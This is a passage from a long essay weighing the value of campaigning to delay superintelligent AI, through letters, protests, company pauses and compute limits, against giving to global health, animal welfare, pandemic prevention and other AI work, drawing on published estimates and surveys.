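Dickens's gift is tiny compared with spending on AI, but significant for a small campaign. Around the time of his donation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund was offering to match up to $1.3 million in gifts to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and up to $900,000 to Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI abilities to policymakers. Technical research attracts much larger sums. In February 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy invited proposals for about $40 million of grants over five months. A month earlier, OpenAI and its partners had announced plans to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure over four years, which averages about three million times Dickens's gift each year.

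Low funding can be a sign of a bargain, or a sign that other donors have looked at the work and judged it poor. Green-Lowe warned that his group would have to close within 30 days because its traditional donors had turned it down, and that closing would damage its relationships with Congress. He thought the donors were making a mistake, but an outsider can't tell from the refusal alone whether he was right.

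Dickens also wrote before company employees and chief executives began calling for slower development in 2026. Advocacy for delay is now less neglected, but it may be more tractable, because more politicians are close to changing their minds. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers a pause a blunder but expects governments to try to control the speed of AI development soon. If he is right, a campaigner can take credit only for bringing a slowdown forward or improving its design.

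### Letters to legislators

Dickens's most useful numbers are about letter-writing. In *Writing Your Representatives*, he starts from two experiments that compared the votes of state legislators randomly chosen to receive messages about a bill with the votes of legislators who received none.

| Experiment | State | Messages per legislator | Increase in votes for the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergan (2009) | New Hampshire | 3 | 20 percentage points |
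| Bergan and Cole (2014) | Michigan | 22 or more | 12 percentage points |

Three messages are surprisingly few to change so many votes, but each New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people and probably hears from very few of them. In Michigan, legislators received 22, 33 or 65 calls, and the effect was slightly weaker among those who received 65. The difference could easily be chance, but it suggests that extra calls stop helping beyond some number.

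To estimate the effect of one message on the fate of a bill, Dickens multiplied three numbers:

chance of changing the outcome = shift in votes per message × number of legislators × chance that each 1% shift in votes flips the result

He used smaller shifts than the experiments found, and took the last number from records of how close past votes in Congress were. For Congress, he adjusted for the larger population and then doubled the number of messages needed, because its members hear more from the public. A member of Congress received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013 and may receive 3,000 now.

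| Legislature | Messages to change one outcome (median) | Cost (median) | 90% range for cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 17,000 | $440,000 | $31,000 to $3.8 million |
| US Congress | 2.2 million | $58 million | $4 million to $500 million |

The cost is mostly volunteers' time, which he values highly because he assumes they earn more than average. The model covers campaigns of ordinary size, which have a small chance of tipping a close vote. It doesn't extend to sending millions of letters, and nobody could get a law passed that way for $58 million.

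The median may also be the wrong figure to use. Expected value depends on the average number of outcomes changed per dollar, and by that measure changing an outcome in Congress costs only $17 million, because letters might work very well. Dickens is uneasy about using the average, since it makes a campaign look better the less anyone knows about it.

If a law would delay superintelligence by a year and takes 2.2 million messages to pass, each message adds about 14 seconds of delay in expectation. The nurse from the earlier example, with $5,000 to give, would have a one-in-11,600 chance of changing the result. A chance above one in 80 million would be enough for her donation to the campaign to do more good than giving the same money to a charity that saves a life with it.

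But this assumes Congress is about to vote on such a bill. She also needs the bill to reach a vote, the president to sign it, and the law to work. If each of these has a one-in-ten chance, given that the earlier ones happen, her chance of causing the delay falls to one in 11.6 million, which is still enough. If each has a one-in-100 chance, it falls to one in 11.6 billion, which is far too low. The experiments provide no information about these three chances. The laws Dickens had in mind for his $58 million were federal versions of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and such safety rules might delay AI very little.

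Even the experimental part of the estimate is weak, because it depends on one bill in each of two state legislatures. Dickens calls his belief in letter-writing weak to moderate, and he doesn't know whether lobbying works better. Lobbyists told him it does, but in surveys congressional staff say personal letters from constituents influence them more. Both groups have reasons to give those answers whether or not they are true. In four field experiments by Camp and colleagues (2024), meetings with lobbyists had no significant effect on legislators' positions. But those experiments involved only three lobbyists, who met each legislator once or twice, and lobbyists usually say their influence comes from long relationships.

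### Protests

Protests are harder to study than letters, because people protest most where opinion is already moving their way. The best studies use the weather to get around this. On 15 April 2009 the Tea Party, a conservative movement, held rallies across the United States, and rain kept people away from some of them. Places equally likely to get rain that day should otherwise have been alike, so later differences between the wet and dry ones were probably due to the size of the rallies. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), the economist Andreas Madestam and colleagues found that each additional protester added roughly 7 to 14 Republican votes in the 2010 elections. Members of Congress whose districts had large rallies also voted more conservatively afterwards.

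In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. He found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6–2.5% in counties near nonviolent protests, while violent protests probably moved white voters towards the Republicans. The nonviolent result comes from comparing similar counties rather than from chance events like rain, so other differences between the counties could explain some of it.

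Hundreds of thousands of people attended the Tea Party rallies, and both major parties could see that many voters cared about the issue. The study measures what one more person adds to a movement of that size. A protest of thirty people outside an AI company's office might get a local news story, or it might show politicians that hardly anyone cares. Tea Party supporters also had candidates to vote for and an election the following year. And researchers tend to study movements that people remember, which leaves out the many that achieved little.

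Dickens is fairly confident that peaceful protests help in general but less confident about small ones, for which he found no good evidence. PauseAI's protests had produced no large visible effects by late 2025. He had expected this but still counts it as weak evidence against the protests.

### Objections to pause groups

Eevee (2024) asked effective altruists online, *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, and got some harsh answers. Marcus Abramovitch argued that nearly all regulation slows AI, so advocates may as well ask for rules that also do something else, such as mandatory testing or better security. Greg Colbourn replied that such rules achieve nothing unless companies have to stop when a test goes badly. This seems right, but it is a better argument for the conditional pause discussed earlier than for an immediate one. Abramovitch also thought a meaningful pause was incredibly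 unlikely. Another supporter answered that an unlikely goal can be worth pursuing when the stakes are high and few people are working on it, which is true only if the chance of success is not too small.

Abramovitch called the protests juvenile and said that protesters had called Altman and Amodei evil. When someone asked for evidence, he linked to a video in which protesters chanted that OpenAI "sucks" and that Amodei is "reckless". He accepted that he might have misremembered but stood by his general point. Ben West thought "reckless" was rather tame for a protest chant, and could imagine a movement that used it winning an international pause.

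Matrice Jacobine had a more serious worry, that AI protesters may look like cranks because they can't point to a scientific consensus as strong as the one on climate. To grow, they might ally with artists and copyright holders, and end up campaigning against image generators that threaten nobody's survival. Supporters replied that the public already favours slowing AI, and that campaigners help to create a consensus by acting as if the issue matters. But one participant pointed out that people can want AI to slow down for reasons unrelated to extinction. The heads of leading companies have since endorsed a slower pace, so the worry about looking like cranks is weaker than it was in 2024.

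Matthew Barnett argued that PauseAI's goal is harmful. He wouldn't accept a five-year delay that cut existential risk by only 0.001 percentage points, because people would wait five years longer for medical cures and other benefits. If the delay cut the risk by ten points, he might campaign for a pause himself, but he finds such a large cut implausible. Under the earlier break-even rule for people now alive, a five-year delay must cut extinction risk by nearly four points. So Barnett and PauseAI disagree mainly about how much a delay would reduce the risk.

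### How six weeks becomes three days

Even if a campaign or a group of employees persuades a company to act, the resulting delay may be short. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effect of Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model by at least six weeks. In the AI Futures Project's model, a six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

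Anthropic has postponed only pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when it learns from an enormous amount of data. Its researchers can still use existing models to run experiments and look for better algorithms, but they lose the extra help the new model would have given them. If that model would have made research 6% faster than the current one does, six weeks without it would set research back by about two and a half days. When training starts in January, it will also benefit from whatever the researchers have learned since November.

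AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes for what could happen after a company pauses large training runs. The company's progress could resume at the old rate, so that a six-week pause causes a six-week delay. Or the company could catch up to where it would have been without the pause, so that there is no lasting delay. AI Impacts expects the actual result to fall between the two. Lifland's estimate puts Anthropic's postponement close to a full catch-up.

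Rivals also keep working while one company pauses. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may well be substantial for Anthropic, but if a competitor overtakes it, the world's progress could slow by less than Anthropic's own. The pause may still be worthwhile, since its main purpose was to improve security and alignment.

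Measures that apply again and again cause much longer delays.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days |
| Waiting 14 days before each new model helps with AI research | 2 weeks until AI can fully automate AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting 60–90 days | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same two milestones |
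| Limiting research on more capable AI to 15% of computing power, from January 2027 | About a year |

The 14-day wait is shorter than Anthropic's postponement, but it applies to every new model, and each wait slows the research that leads to the next one. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get similar results, estimating that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement with Lifland doesn't confirm the model. They explain that the delay is so short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared Amodei's plan to driving towards a cliff in fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, but changed the 50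 to 85 after reading about the 14 days.

The estimate in the last row comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). In the paper's example, a company devotes 64% of its computing power to making AI more capable, so limiting that share to 15% would force it to move most of this computing power to customers, safety research or other uses. Larsen and Dean call the estimate rough, and think a year is probably too short to prevent a takeover unless governments use the time to agree on something more durable.

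A lasting reduction in the growth of computing power can cause even more delay than a single postponement, because the delay grows over time. In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. If that length would have doubled every four months, it now doubles every eight, so a level of ability four doublings away arrives 16 months late, and one eight doublings away arrives 32 months late.

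### Employees, officials, donors and voters

How much delay a person can cause therefore depends heavily on which decisions she can influence. The table uses the estimates above to compare four people. The one-point increases in the first two rows are made up, and the last two rows assume that Congress is about to vote on a bill that would cause a year's delay.

| Person | What she does | Expected delay |
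|---|---|---|
| Government official | Raises the chance of the 15% limit by one percentage point | 3.7 days |
| AI company employee | Raises the chance of a lasting 14-day wait by one percentage point | 7 hours |
| Donor | Pays for $40,000 worth of letters | 6 hours |
| Voter | Writes one letter | 14 seconds |

An official who makes a binding limit one percentage point more likely causes more expected delay than Anthropic's entire six-week postponement. Very few officials can do this. Those who can may have only one good opportunity, perhaps after an accident, and will need a workable proposal ready when it comes. Outsiders can help by writing one. After the employees' open letter in July, the AI Futures Project spent most of a week working out how the United States could slow its own companies. The group's work has reached at least one senior official, since Vice President JD Vance read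 its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, according to Axios, though that doesn't commit him to acting on it.

An employee who leaves an AI company probably causes very little delay. If 5,000 equally productive researchers drive AI progress and one of them stops for a year, progress falls behind by less than two hours, even if nobody replaces her. She may do more by explaining her reasons. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He claims that once a few people have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but companies do compete hard for researchers, and a candidate can pass on the message in a minute.

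Employees can also act together, as they did with the July letter, though it is hard to say how much difference they made. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* records that Anthropic endorsed the letter and that several of Anthropic's founders and OpenAI's head of safety signed it. Some of these people may already have wanted a way to slow down and found it easier to say so once their staff had.

For donors, the choice of organisation probably matters more than the size of the gift. Paying for another copy of a form letter may do almost nothing, while the same sum could keep open a small group that knows the right members of Congress. Tax rules also affect the choice. Dickens considers political groups separately because most of his charitable money is in a fund that can't support them. Donors without time to compare organisations might want to rely on an expert. Dickens looked for one he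 could trust, but decided to do the research himself.

Voting does little, since elections are rarely decided by one vote or by AI policy. Writing to a representative is probably more effective, and signing a ready-made letter takes about two minutes. A commenter on *i asked my senator to slow ai* thought it could be several orders of magnitude more effective than voting, but still at least ten times less effective than other uses of the same effort, such as writing a good introduction to AI risk for beginners. The commenter gave no evidence for either figure. The advice is plausible for someone who writes unusually well, but most people would need far longer than two minutes to write a good introduction.

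## Comparison with global health, animal welfare and other risks

Money spent on a pause campaign cannot also buy malaria nets. To be a priority, delay has to do more good than the best other use of the same money or time, not just some good on balance.

### The price of a day

One rough online estimate values delay in charity dollars, using figures from GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the most cost-effective ways to save and improve lives. If another $300 million would save about 30,000 lives, saving each life would cost $10,000. Most of those saved are young children, who might live another 55 years, or 20,000 days, so each day of life would cost about $0.50.

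If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, a day's delay would give roughly 10 billion people a 10% chance of living one day longer, which is a billion days of life in expectation. A charity would need $500 million to do as much. Each second of delay would be worth nearly $5,800, so a $40,000 gift to a pause campaign would match the same gift to charity if it delayed AI by seven seconds.

Current figures make delay less valuable by this measure. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts the cost of saving a life at between $3,500 and $5,500, depending on the programme. At $4,500, a day of life costs about 23 cents. The population is also about 8 billion rather than 10 billion, so a day's delay is worth $180 million and the $40,000 gift has to buy 19 seconds of delay. Delay is worth fewer dollars because each dollar could save more lives elsewhere, not because the danger from AI has changed.

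The $180 million is only what donors should be willing to divert from charity for a day's delay. People in rich countries would pay far more than 23 cents to live another day. One reader of the estimate pointed out that no one is offering to sell a day's delay for $180 million. If someone did, donors would soon run short of money, since GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* records $427 million directed to charities in a year, enough for less than two and a half days.

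### Postponing deaths and preventing them

The estimate leaves out the roughly 170,000 people who die during the extra day. If superintelligence has a 90% chance of succeeding and giving each of them 30 more years, a day's delay deprives them of 1.7 billion expected days of life. Postponing the possible catastrophe gains only 1 billion days, or 0.8 billion with the correct population. A delay that only postpones the danger therefore does more harm than good, and the $180 million gain becomes a loss of about $200 million.

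The case for delay therefore depends on whether it makes the catastrophe less likely. The table assumes that each person killed by AI would lose 70 years of life, the 40 that an average person has left plus the 30 that superintelligence would have added.

| Percentage points of risk removed by a year's delay | Value of one day's delay | Delay a $40,000 gift must buy to match charity |
|---|---|---|
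| 0 | −$200 million | None is enough |
| 0.1 | −$70 million | None is enough |
| 0.2 | $55 million | 1 minute |
| 1 | $1.1 billion | 3 seconds |
| 5 | $6.1 billion | 0.6 seconds |

Delay breaks even if each year of it reduces risk by about 0.16 percentage points. This threshold is lower than the 0.75 points in the earlier break-even rule, mainly because it is calculated in years rather than lives.

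If each year of delay lowers extinction risk by one percentage point, a pause campaign looks very good when a law is within reach. On Dickens's figures, spending $40,000 on letters adds six hours of expected delay when Congress is about to vote on a suitable bill. If the bill faces three further hurdles, each with a one-in-ten chance of being cleared, the expected delay falls to 22 seconds, which is still nearly seven times as good as giving the money to charity. If each chance is one in 100, the expected delay is about a fiftieth of a second, and the letters do less than a hundredth as much good as charity. These figures ignore future generations.

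### The case for proven charity

A malaria net costs about $6, but saving a life with nets costs about $5,500. GiveWell (2021) explains the gap. Most people who receive a net would not have died of malaria without it. Nets also get holes, mosquitoes become resistant to the insecticide, and some people don't sleep under their nets. Charities can measure most of this, partly by sending surveyors from house to house to check whether people still use their nets.

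GiveWell also tries to subtract what other funders would have done. Its largest grant so far is $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo. GiveWell estimates that the grant will pay for 92 million nets, half of which would not otherwise have reached anyone, and will prevent about 67,000 deaths, at a cost of about $4,100 per death prevented.

Global health donors can use cost-effectiveness estimates to correct their mistakes. In 2020, GiveWell estimated that malaria medicine saved a life for $2,000 in Burkina Faso but $8,000 in Chad, so a donor who had funded the program in Chad could choose Burkina Faso next time. Supporters of delay get much less feedback. If a law passes, they may not know whether their letters to legislators mattered, and if no catastrophe follows, nobody can tell whether the law prevented one.

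The option with the highest estimate tends to be one whose estimate is too high, and the problem is worse when the data are poor. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a dataset that inspired the organisation's founder, in which the best health treatments were 15,000 times as cost-effective as the worst. Researchers later found errors that had exaggerated the top result, though the best treatments stayed at the top after correction. A sevenfold advantage for letters to Congress is a small margin when such errors can occur even with evidence from randomised trials.

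This is a good reason to discount estimates of the value of delay, but not to ignore them. Nobody can run a randomised trial of preventing human extinction, so a donor who requires one will never fund work on the problem.

### Needs after the aid cuts

Donors to global health can also point to an emergency. In 2025 the United States cancelled much of its foreign aid, and other rich countries reduced theirs. *Impact of two decades of humanitarian and development assistance* (2026), a study in The Lancet Global Health, projects 9.4 million extra deaths by 2030 if recent trends continue, with a range of 6.2 to 12.6 million. About 2.5 million of them would be children under five. The projection under severe cuts is 22.6 million extra deaths. ISGlobal, a research institute in Barcelona that took part in the study, considers the milder scenario closer to what is happening.

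Other estimates concern American cuts alone. The Center for Global Development (2025) calculated in June that cancelled programmes could cause as many as 500,000 to 700,000 extra deaths a year. Devex's *Aid cuts could lead to millions of deaths by decade’s end* gives the same think tank's later figure of 1.6 million a year if funding commitments don't change. It also reports an estimate by Brooke Nichols of Boston University that over 787,000 people had already died from cuts to health programmes.

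These figures come from models, since nobody can count the people who would have lived. The Lancet study bases its estimate on death rates having fallen more in countries that received more aid. CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030* summarises the results for 93 countries, where higher aid went with a 23% fall in mortality over two decades. Aid may not have caused all of that fall, and governments may replace some of the lost aid. But bed nets and medicine save lives, so withdrawing them would very likely kill a great many people.

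The cuts don't seem to have made lives much cheaper to save. Bill Gates said in May 2025 that his foundation normally saved lives for $2,000 or $3,000 and was now doing so for less, but GiveWell's Congo grant costs more than that per life saved. Charities could still use much more money, though. Giving What We Can's *Finishing the fight* reports that one charity, the Against Malaria Foundation, is about $200 million short for its 2026 net distributions.

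The projected 9.4 million deaths equal the expected deaths from about a 0.12% chance of everyone dying. For someone who puts the probability of extinction from AI at 10%, the expected deaths from AI are about 85 times higher. However, a donor can be fairly confident that $5,000 will prevent one of the projected deaths, but not that it will help prevent extinction.

### Saving lives when time may be short

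Malaria nets would lose less of their value than it might seem if superintelligence arrived within a few years, whether AI then cured malaria or killed the children the nets had saved.

Suppose superintelligence arrives in five years, and a child saved today would live another 55 years if AI doesn't kill everyone. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, her expected remaining life falls to 50 years. At a 50% chance it falls to 30, and the cost of adding a year to a child's life rises from about $80 to $150. This increase affects the comparison much less than the uncertainty about what a pause campaign can achieve.

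If AI goes well, short timelines make saving a life more valuable. A child saved from malaria in 2027 would survive until superintelligence can cure her diseases, and might then live for the 1,400 years Bostrom estimates. This counters the suggestion that donors should leave malaria for AI to solve, since AI cannot save a child who has already died. It doesn't favor global health charity over preventing extinction, because people saved from extinction would live just as long.

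Slow projects lose much more. Suppose a programme to reform health systems or farming laws would start to help in 2040. If there is a 50% chance that superintelligence will by then have made the programme unnecessary or killed everyone, the programme loses half its expected value. This is roughly the discount on Erdil's view, since his median date for full automation is 2040. The discount is far larger on the forecasts of Lifland and colleagues. GiveWell plans to grant at least $2.5 billion for malaria between 2027 and 2032, and a donor who shared those forecasts would want as much of it as possible spent at the start.

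If superintelligence makes existing laws and customs permanent, a reform that takes hold just before it arrives could matter far longer than an ordinary one. 80,000 Hours advises people who work on other causes to consider how AI might affect those causes, such as whether it will make factory farming better or worse.

### Animals

80,000 Hours estimates that around a trillion animals die in factory farms each year. Most are fish and smaller creatures, but many billions are chickens. Charities that try to end factory farming receive about $400 million a year, or $1 for every 2,500 animals.

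The best-known success in animal welfare is a campaign to persuade companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. It cost about $85 million over ten years and spared around a billion hens a life in a cage, or about 8.5 cents per hen. At that rate, the $4,500 that saves one child's life could spare about 53,000 hens. A donor should prefer to fund the campaign if sparing one hen a life in a cage does as much good as giving a person nine more hours of life.

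Many people would accept this comparison between hens and human lives, and many others would find it absurd. The cost of sparing a hen from a cage is also less certain than the cost of saving a child with bed nets. Some companies might have changed suppliers without the campaign, and the remaining ones may be harder to persuade. Hens outside cages can still suffer a great deal. But even if a new campaign were only a tenth as effective, it would do more good than nets for the same money if sparing one hen was worth at least about four days of human life.

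Counting animals could also make delay look worse. If a safe superintelligence would quickly end factory farming, perhaps by making meat without animals, each day of delay condemns another 2.7 billion animals. If each animal counted for as much as nine hours of human life, the loss would equal a billion days of human life, more than half the human loss in the earlier calculation. A fish or an insect might count for much less.

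Superintelligence might do nothing for animals, or it might help people farm them more intensively and eventually on other planets. Dickens worries that AI could serve humans but treat animals badly. He supposes that AI aligned with humans has an 80% chance of being good for animals, which leaves a 20% chance that it isn't. Work on this problem receives much less than a fifth of the money that goes to AI safety, so he concludes that an extra dollar probably does more good on this problem than on AI safety.

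The calculation uses neglectedness as a stand-in for cost-effectiveness. Suppose the animal problem is a fifth as important as AI safety but gets a fiftieth of the money. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to what others already spend, it does ten times as much good for animals. This holds only if the two problems are about equally tractable. People have begun to train and test chatbots for their attitudes to animals, but nobody knows whether this will affect how a superintelligence treats animals.

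Dickens still gave to a pause campaign. He thinks AI safety would be a better cause than animal welfare if both received the same funding, and that the kinds of AI advocacy he supports may be even more neglected than animal welfare. His argument therefore supports moving money out of well-funded alignment research more than out of advocacy for delay.

Human extinction would also end factory farming. Like the altruists who focus on preventing suffering, someone who thinks farmed animals suffer more than people benefit may therefore care more about how people and AI treat animals than about delay.

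### Pandemics and nuclear war

Engineered pandemics come closest to AI among threats to human survival. Toby Ord puts the chance that they cause an existential catastrophe this century at about one in 30, compared with one in ten for AI. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of extinction from any pandemic at one in 22,000. This is more than 700 times lower than Ord's pandemic estimate, partly because it excludes pandemics that destroy civilisation without killing everyone.

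Preparing for pandemics has several practical advantages over delaying AI. Laboratories could detect a new disease early by testing waste water for genetic material that is becoming more common. Governments could stockpile better masks and install ultraviolet lights that sterilise the air. Even if the feared engineered virus never appears, these measures would save lives by protecting people against natural diseases such as Covid-19, which killed more than 20 million people.

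Efforts to prevent pandemics also face less organised opposition than efforts to delay superintelligent AI, because nobody profits from moving closer to a deadly pandemic. In *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to power plants whose profits rise as they enrich uranium further, up to an unknown point at which the atmosphere ignites and everyone dies.

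80,000 Hours estimates that the world spends under $10 billion a year on preventing the worst pandemics, compared with $1.6 trillion on climate change. Fewer than 10,000 people work on reducing the dangers of AI. A donor who trusts Ord's figures might still put AI first, but one who thinks delaying it is almost impossible could reasonably choose pandemic prevention. The causes also overlap, because AI can help people build biological weapons, and a misaligned AI might use them itself. Masks and clean air would make an attack by either less deadly.

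Nuclear war ranks much lower than AI if only extinction counts. Ord puts the existential risk from it at about one in 1,000 this century, a hundredth of his figure for AI. But a war that killed a billion people would be appalling even if civilisation recovered. To use a made-up number, a 10% chance of such a war would mean 100 million expected deaths, an eighth of the 800 million from a 10% chance of extinction. People who care only about the present generation should therefore take nuclear war more seriously than longtermists do.

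### Other work on AI

The closest competitor to delay is work that makes AI safer in the time available. According to 80,000 Hours, about 1,000 people work on aligning and controlling AI. If a one-year delay gives each of them another year to work, it adds about 1,000 years of research. One more researcher working for a year adds as much research as about nine hours of delay.

Someone who would be an average researcher should therefore spend a year campaigning instead only if she expects to cause more than nine hours of delay. The AI company employee in the earlier example caused seven hours of delay by making a regular 14-day wait slightly more likely. By this measure, that did a little less good than a year of average research would have. Research also doesn't delay cures.

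The comparison undervalues delay in other respects. Delay gives governments more time as well as researchers, and some research has to happen in sequence, so extra people cannot always replace extra months. Each additional researcher also adds less as AI does more of the research. A large foundation may find it easy to fund alignment research but politically awkward to fund protests, which leaves small donors with better opportunities in advocacy.

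Other AI work tries to prevent a few people from using AI to seize power. MacAskill thinks that people in effective altruism and AI safety devote perhaps 10 to 100 times as much money and labour to misalignment as to this danger, after adjusting for quality. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) gives AI-enabled power grabs a prominent place beside misalignment and says that only a handful of people work on the problem.

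This looks like Dickens's argument about animals, and again neglect alone doesn't make the problem tractable. But research on power grabs has some obvious targets, such as secret loyalties that a company's executives might build into a model. A pause would leave more time to look for these loyalties, although a pause run by one government might also increase that government's power.

### How altruists rank the causes

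People who study these comparisons disagree, though AI has risen steadily in their rankings. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025) analysed answers from about 1,850 people involved in effective altruism. AI risks and global health tied for first, and about 70% of respondents considered each a top or near-top priority. AI was the top priority for 35%, global health for 30%, animal welfare for 21% and biosecurity for 15%. Global health had been well ahead in the first survey in 2015.

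80,000 Hours now puts AI at the top of its list. In February 2026, MacAskill asked 16 people at a meeting on existential risk where they would send a highly capable person who could work on anything. They put concentration of power ahead of misalignment.

| Place | 2024 survey of effective altruists | 80,000 Hours | MacAskill's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI risks (tied) | AI that seeks power | Concentration of power through AI |
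| 2 | Global health and poverty (tied) | Extreme concentration of power | Misaligned AI that seeks power |
| 3 | Biosecurity | Engineered pandemics | AI's effect on reasoning and cooperation (tied) |
| 4 | Animal welfare | Emerging challenges such as digital minds | Governance after human-level AI (tied) |

None of these lists ranks delay, because they compare problems rather than remedies. MacAskill's results didn't include global health or farm animals, and he stressed that the sample was tiny and probably unrepresentative.

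In the larger survey, respondents who considered themselves highly engaged would give 39% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes and 30% to helping people in the near term. Less engaged respondents would give 30% and 46%. People may come to prioritise AI as they learn more about it, but those who disagree with the movement's direction may also drift away. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

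Few respondents wanted everything to go to one cause. On average, they allocated 37% of resources to people in the near term, 35% to longtermist causes and 24% to animals in the near term. Although the movement considers AI one of the two most important problems, the average share for AI risks alone was 23% in an earlier round, *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*.

80,000 Hours says its ranking depends mainly on the assumptions that AI will be transformative and may come soon, that preventing catastrophes and helping future generations matter enormously, and that people should take chances on projects that may achieve nothing. Without these assumptions, factory farming and global health would rank higher. If animals also didn't matter morally, global health might come first. But if human-level AI arrived by 2030, AI and pandemics might still be the top problems for someone who cared only about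 people alive today.

Its ranking of everything except AI is also going out of date, because in 2025 it stopped actively investigating problems unrelated to AI. And it warns that the choice of problem is only part of the decision. A person may do 100 times as much good in a job that suits her, which can easily outweigh the difference between two causes.

Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* says that "very little" rigorous research compares causes, and that many decisions about how to divide money between them are surprisingly unsystematic. In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a fund that uses a model to choose among global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. Its first round split more than $700,000 among all three, according to Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund*. A commenter on *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund* objected that half the research team had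 been strong advocates for animals while none seemed especially interested in global health. The researchers' backgrounds are a legitimate concern because the model's results depend on many judgements they make about morality and AI.

### Whether AI doom distracts from present harms

Some critics object that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from the damage AI already does, such as discrimination, misinformation and poor conditions for the workers who help train it. Müller and Spielkamp make this argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates the effects of automated systems. They accept that long-term risks are real but think those risks get far too much attention and money.

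Critics say that people who warn about superintelligence treat its arrival as inevitable, which leaves citizens to discuss how to align it rather than whether anyone should build it. They also object to multiplying a guessed probability by billions of future lives, because the result is so large that it outweighs any present injustice. In their view, this method looks neutral but favours whatever is easy to count over dignity and justice. They add that AI companies can fund research on distant dangers while avoiding responsibility for what their products do now.

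The first and last of these complaints don't apply well to people who want delay. Campaigners for a ban reject the idea that superintelligence is inevitable, and a ban would hurt the companies' business far more than an audit for discrimination would. The complaint about enormous numbers is stronger, at least against arguments that rely on future generations. But someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone alive has reason to be alarmed without counting trillions of future people.

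Müller and Spielkamp also suggest that people who calculate risks overlook long chains of events. Human rights violations could weaken democracy, which could leave countries unable to cooperate when a real threat to survival appears. They admit this needs more research. If they are right, protecting democratic institutions is partly a way to prevent extinction, and a treaty to delay superintelligence would depend on those institutions more than most policies would.

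Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make people care less about present harms. In three online experiments, more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain read different accounts of AI, some of them apocalyptic, and then said how worried they were about various dangers. Those who had read about catastrophe were just as concerned about present problems, and participants generally worried more about bias, misinformation and lost jobs than about extinction. Gilardi said in comments published by the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

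This is good evidence that a reader can worry about both. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further and argues for a general presumption that claims of distraction are false. The experiments don't support a claim that strong, because they measured what people said shortly after reading something, whereas Müller and Spielkamp are mostly concerned with where foundations send money and how legislators spend their time.

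Public opinion may push pause campaigns to focus on present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages dealt with jobs, relationships or mental health. A campaign that focuses on these harms risks winning a law against them that does nothing to delay superintelligence.

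Causes compete for money more than they compete for concern. Müller and Spielkamp note that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave $336 million to AI safety. If it stopped funding AI safety, much of the money might well go to malaria rather than to groups like AlgorithmWatch that work on harms such as biased software, since the foundation has also committed $1 billion to GiveWell's grants.

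Efforts to reduce long-term AI risks and efforts to reduce present harms probably conflict most over legislators' time. Müller and Spielkamp describe a fellowship, funded by Open Philanthropy, that placed a technology adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that people worried about long-term risks gained access, but not that the Senate would otherwise have passed stronger protections against present harms. Outside testing and disclosure of incidents would help both efforts. A treaty to stop superintelligence would do little for someone wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm, and a senator who spends a year negotiating the treaty has less time to help that person.

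## Family, friends and a life of one's own

The comparisons so far assume that people can send their time and money wherever it does the most good, but most people also have families, friends and plans of their own. A mother of two young children could spend two evenings a week campaigning to delay superintelligence, but this would take about 300 hours a year from her time with them. Philosophers have argued about choices like hers for more than fifty years, though usually with famine in mind.

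### What morality can demand of a parent

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Peter Singer (1972) argued that anyone who can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance ought to do it. Someone who walks past a drowning child should wade in, even if it muddies their clothes. Singer thought it made no difference whether the child was nearby or thousands of miles away, or whether other people could also help and did nothing. He accepted that people ought therefore to be "working full time" to relieve great suffering, with some allowance for exhaustion making them less useful.

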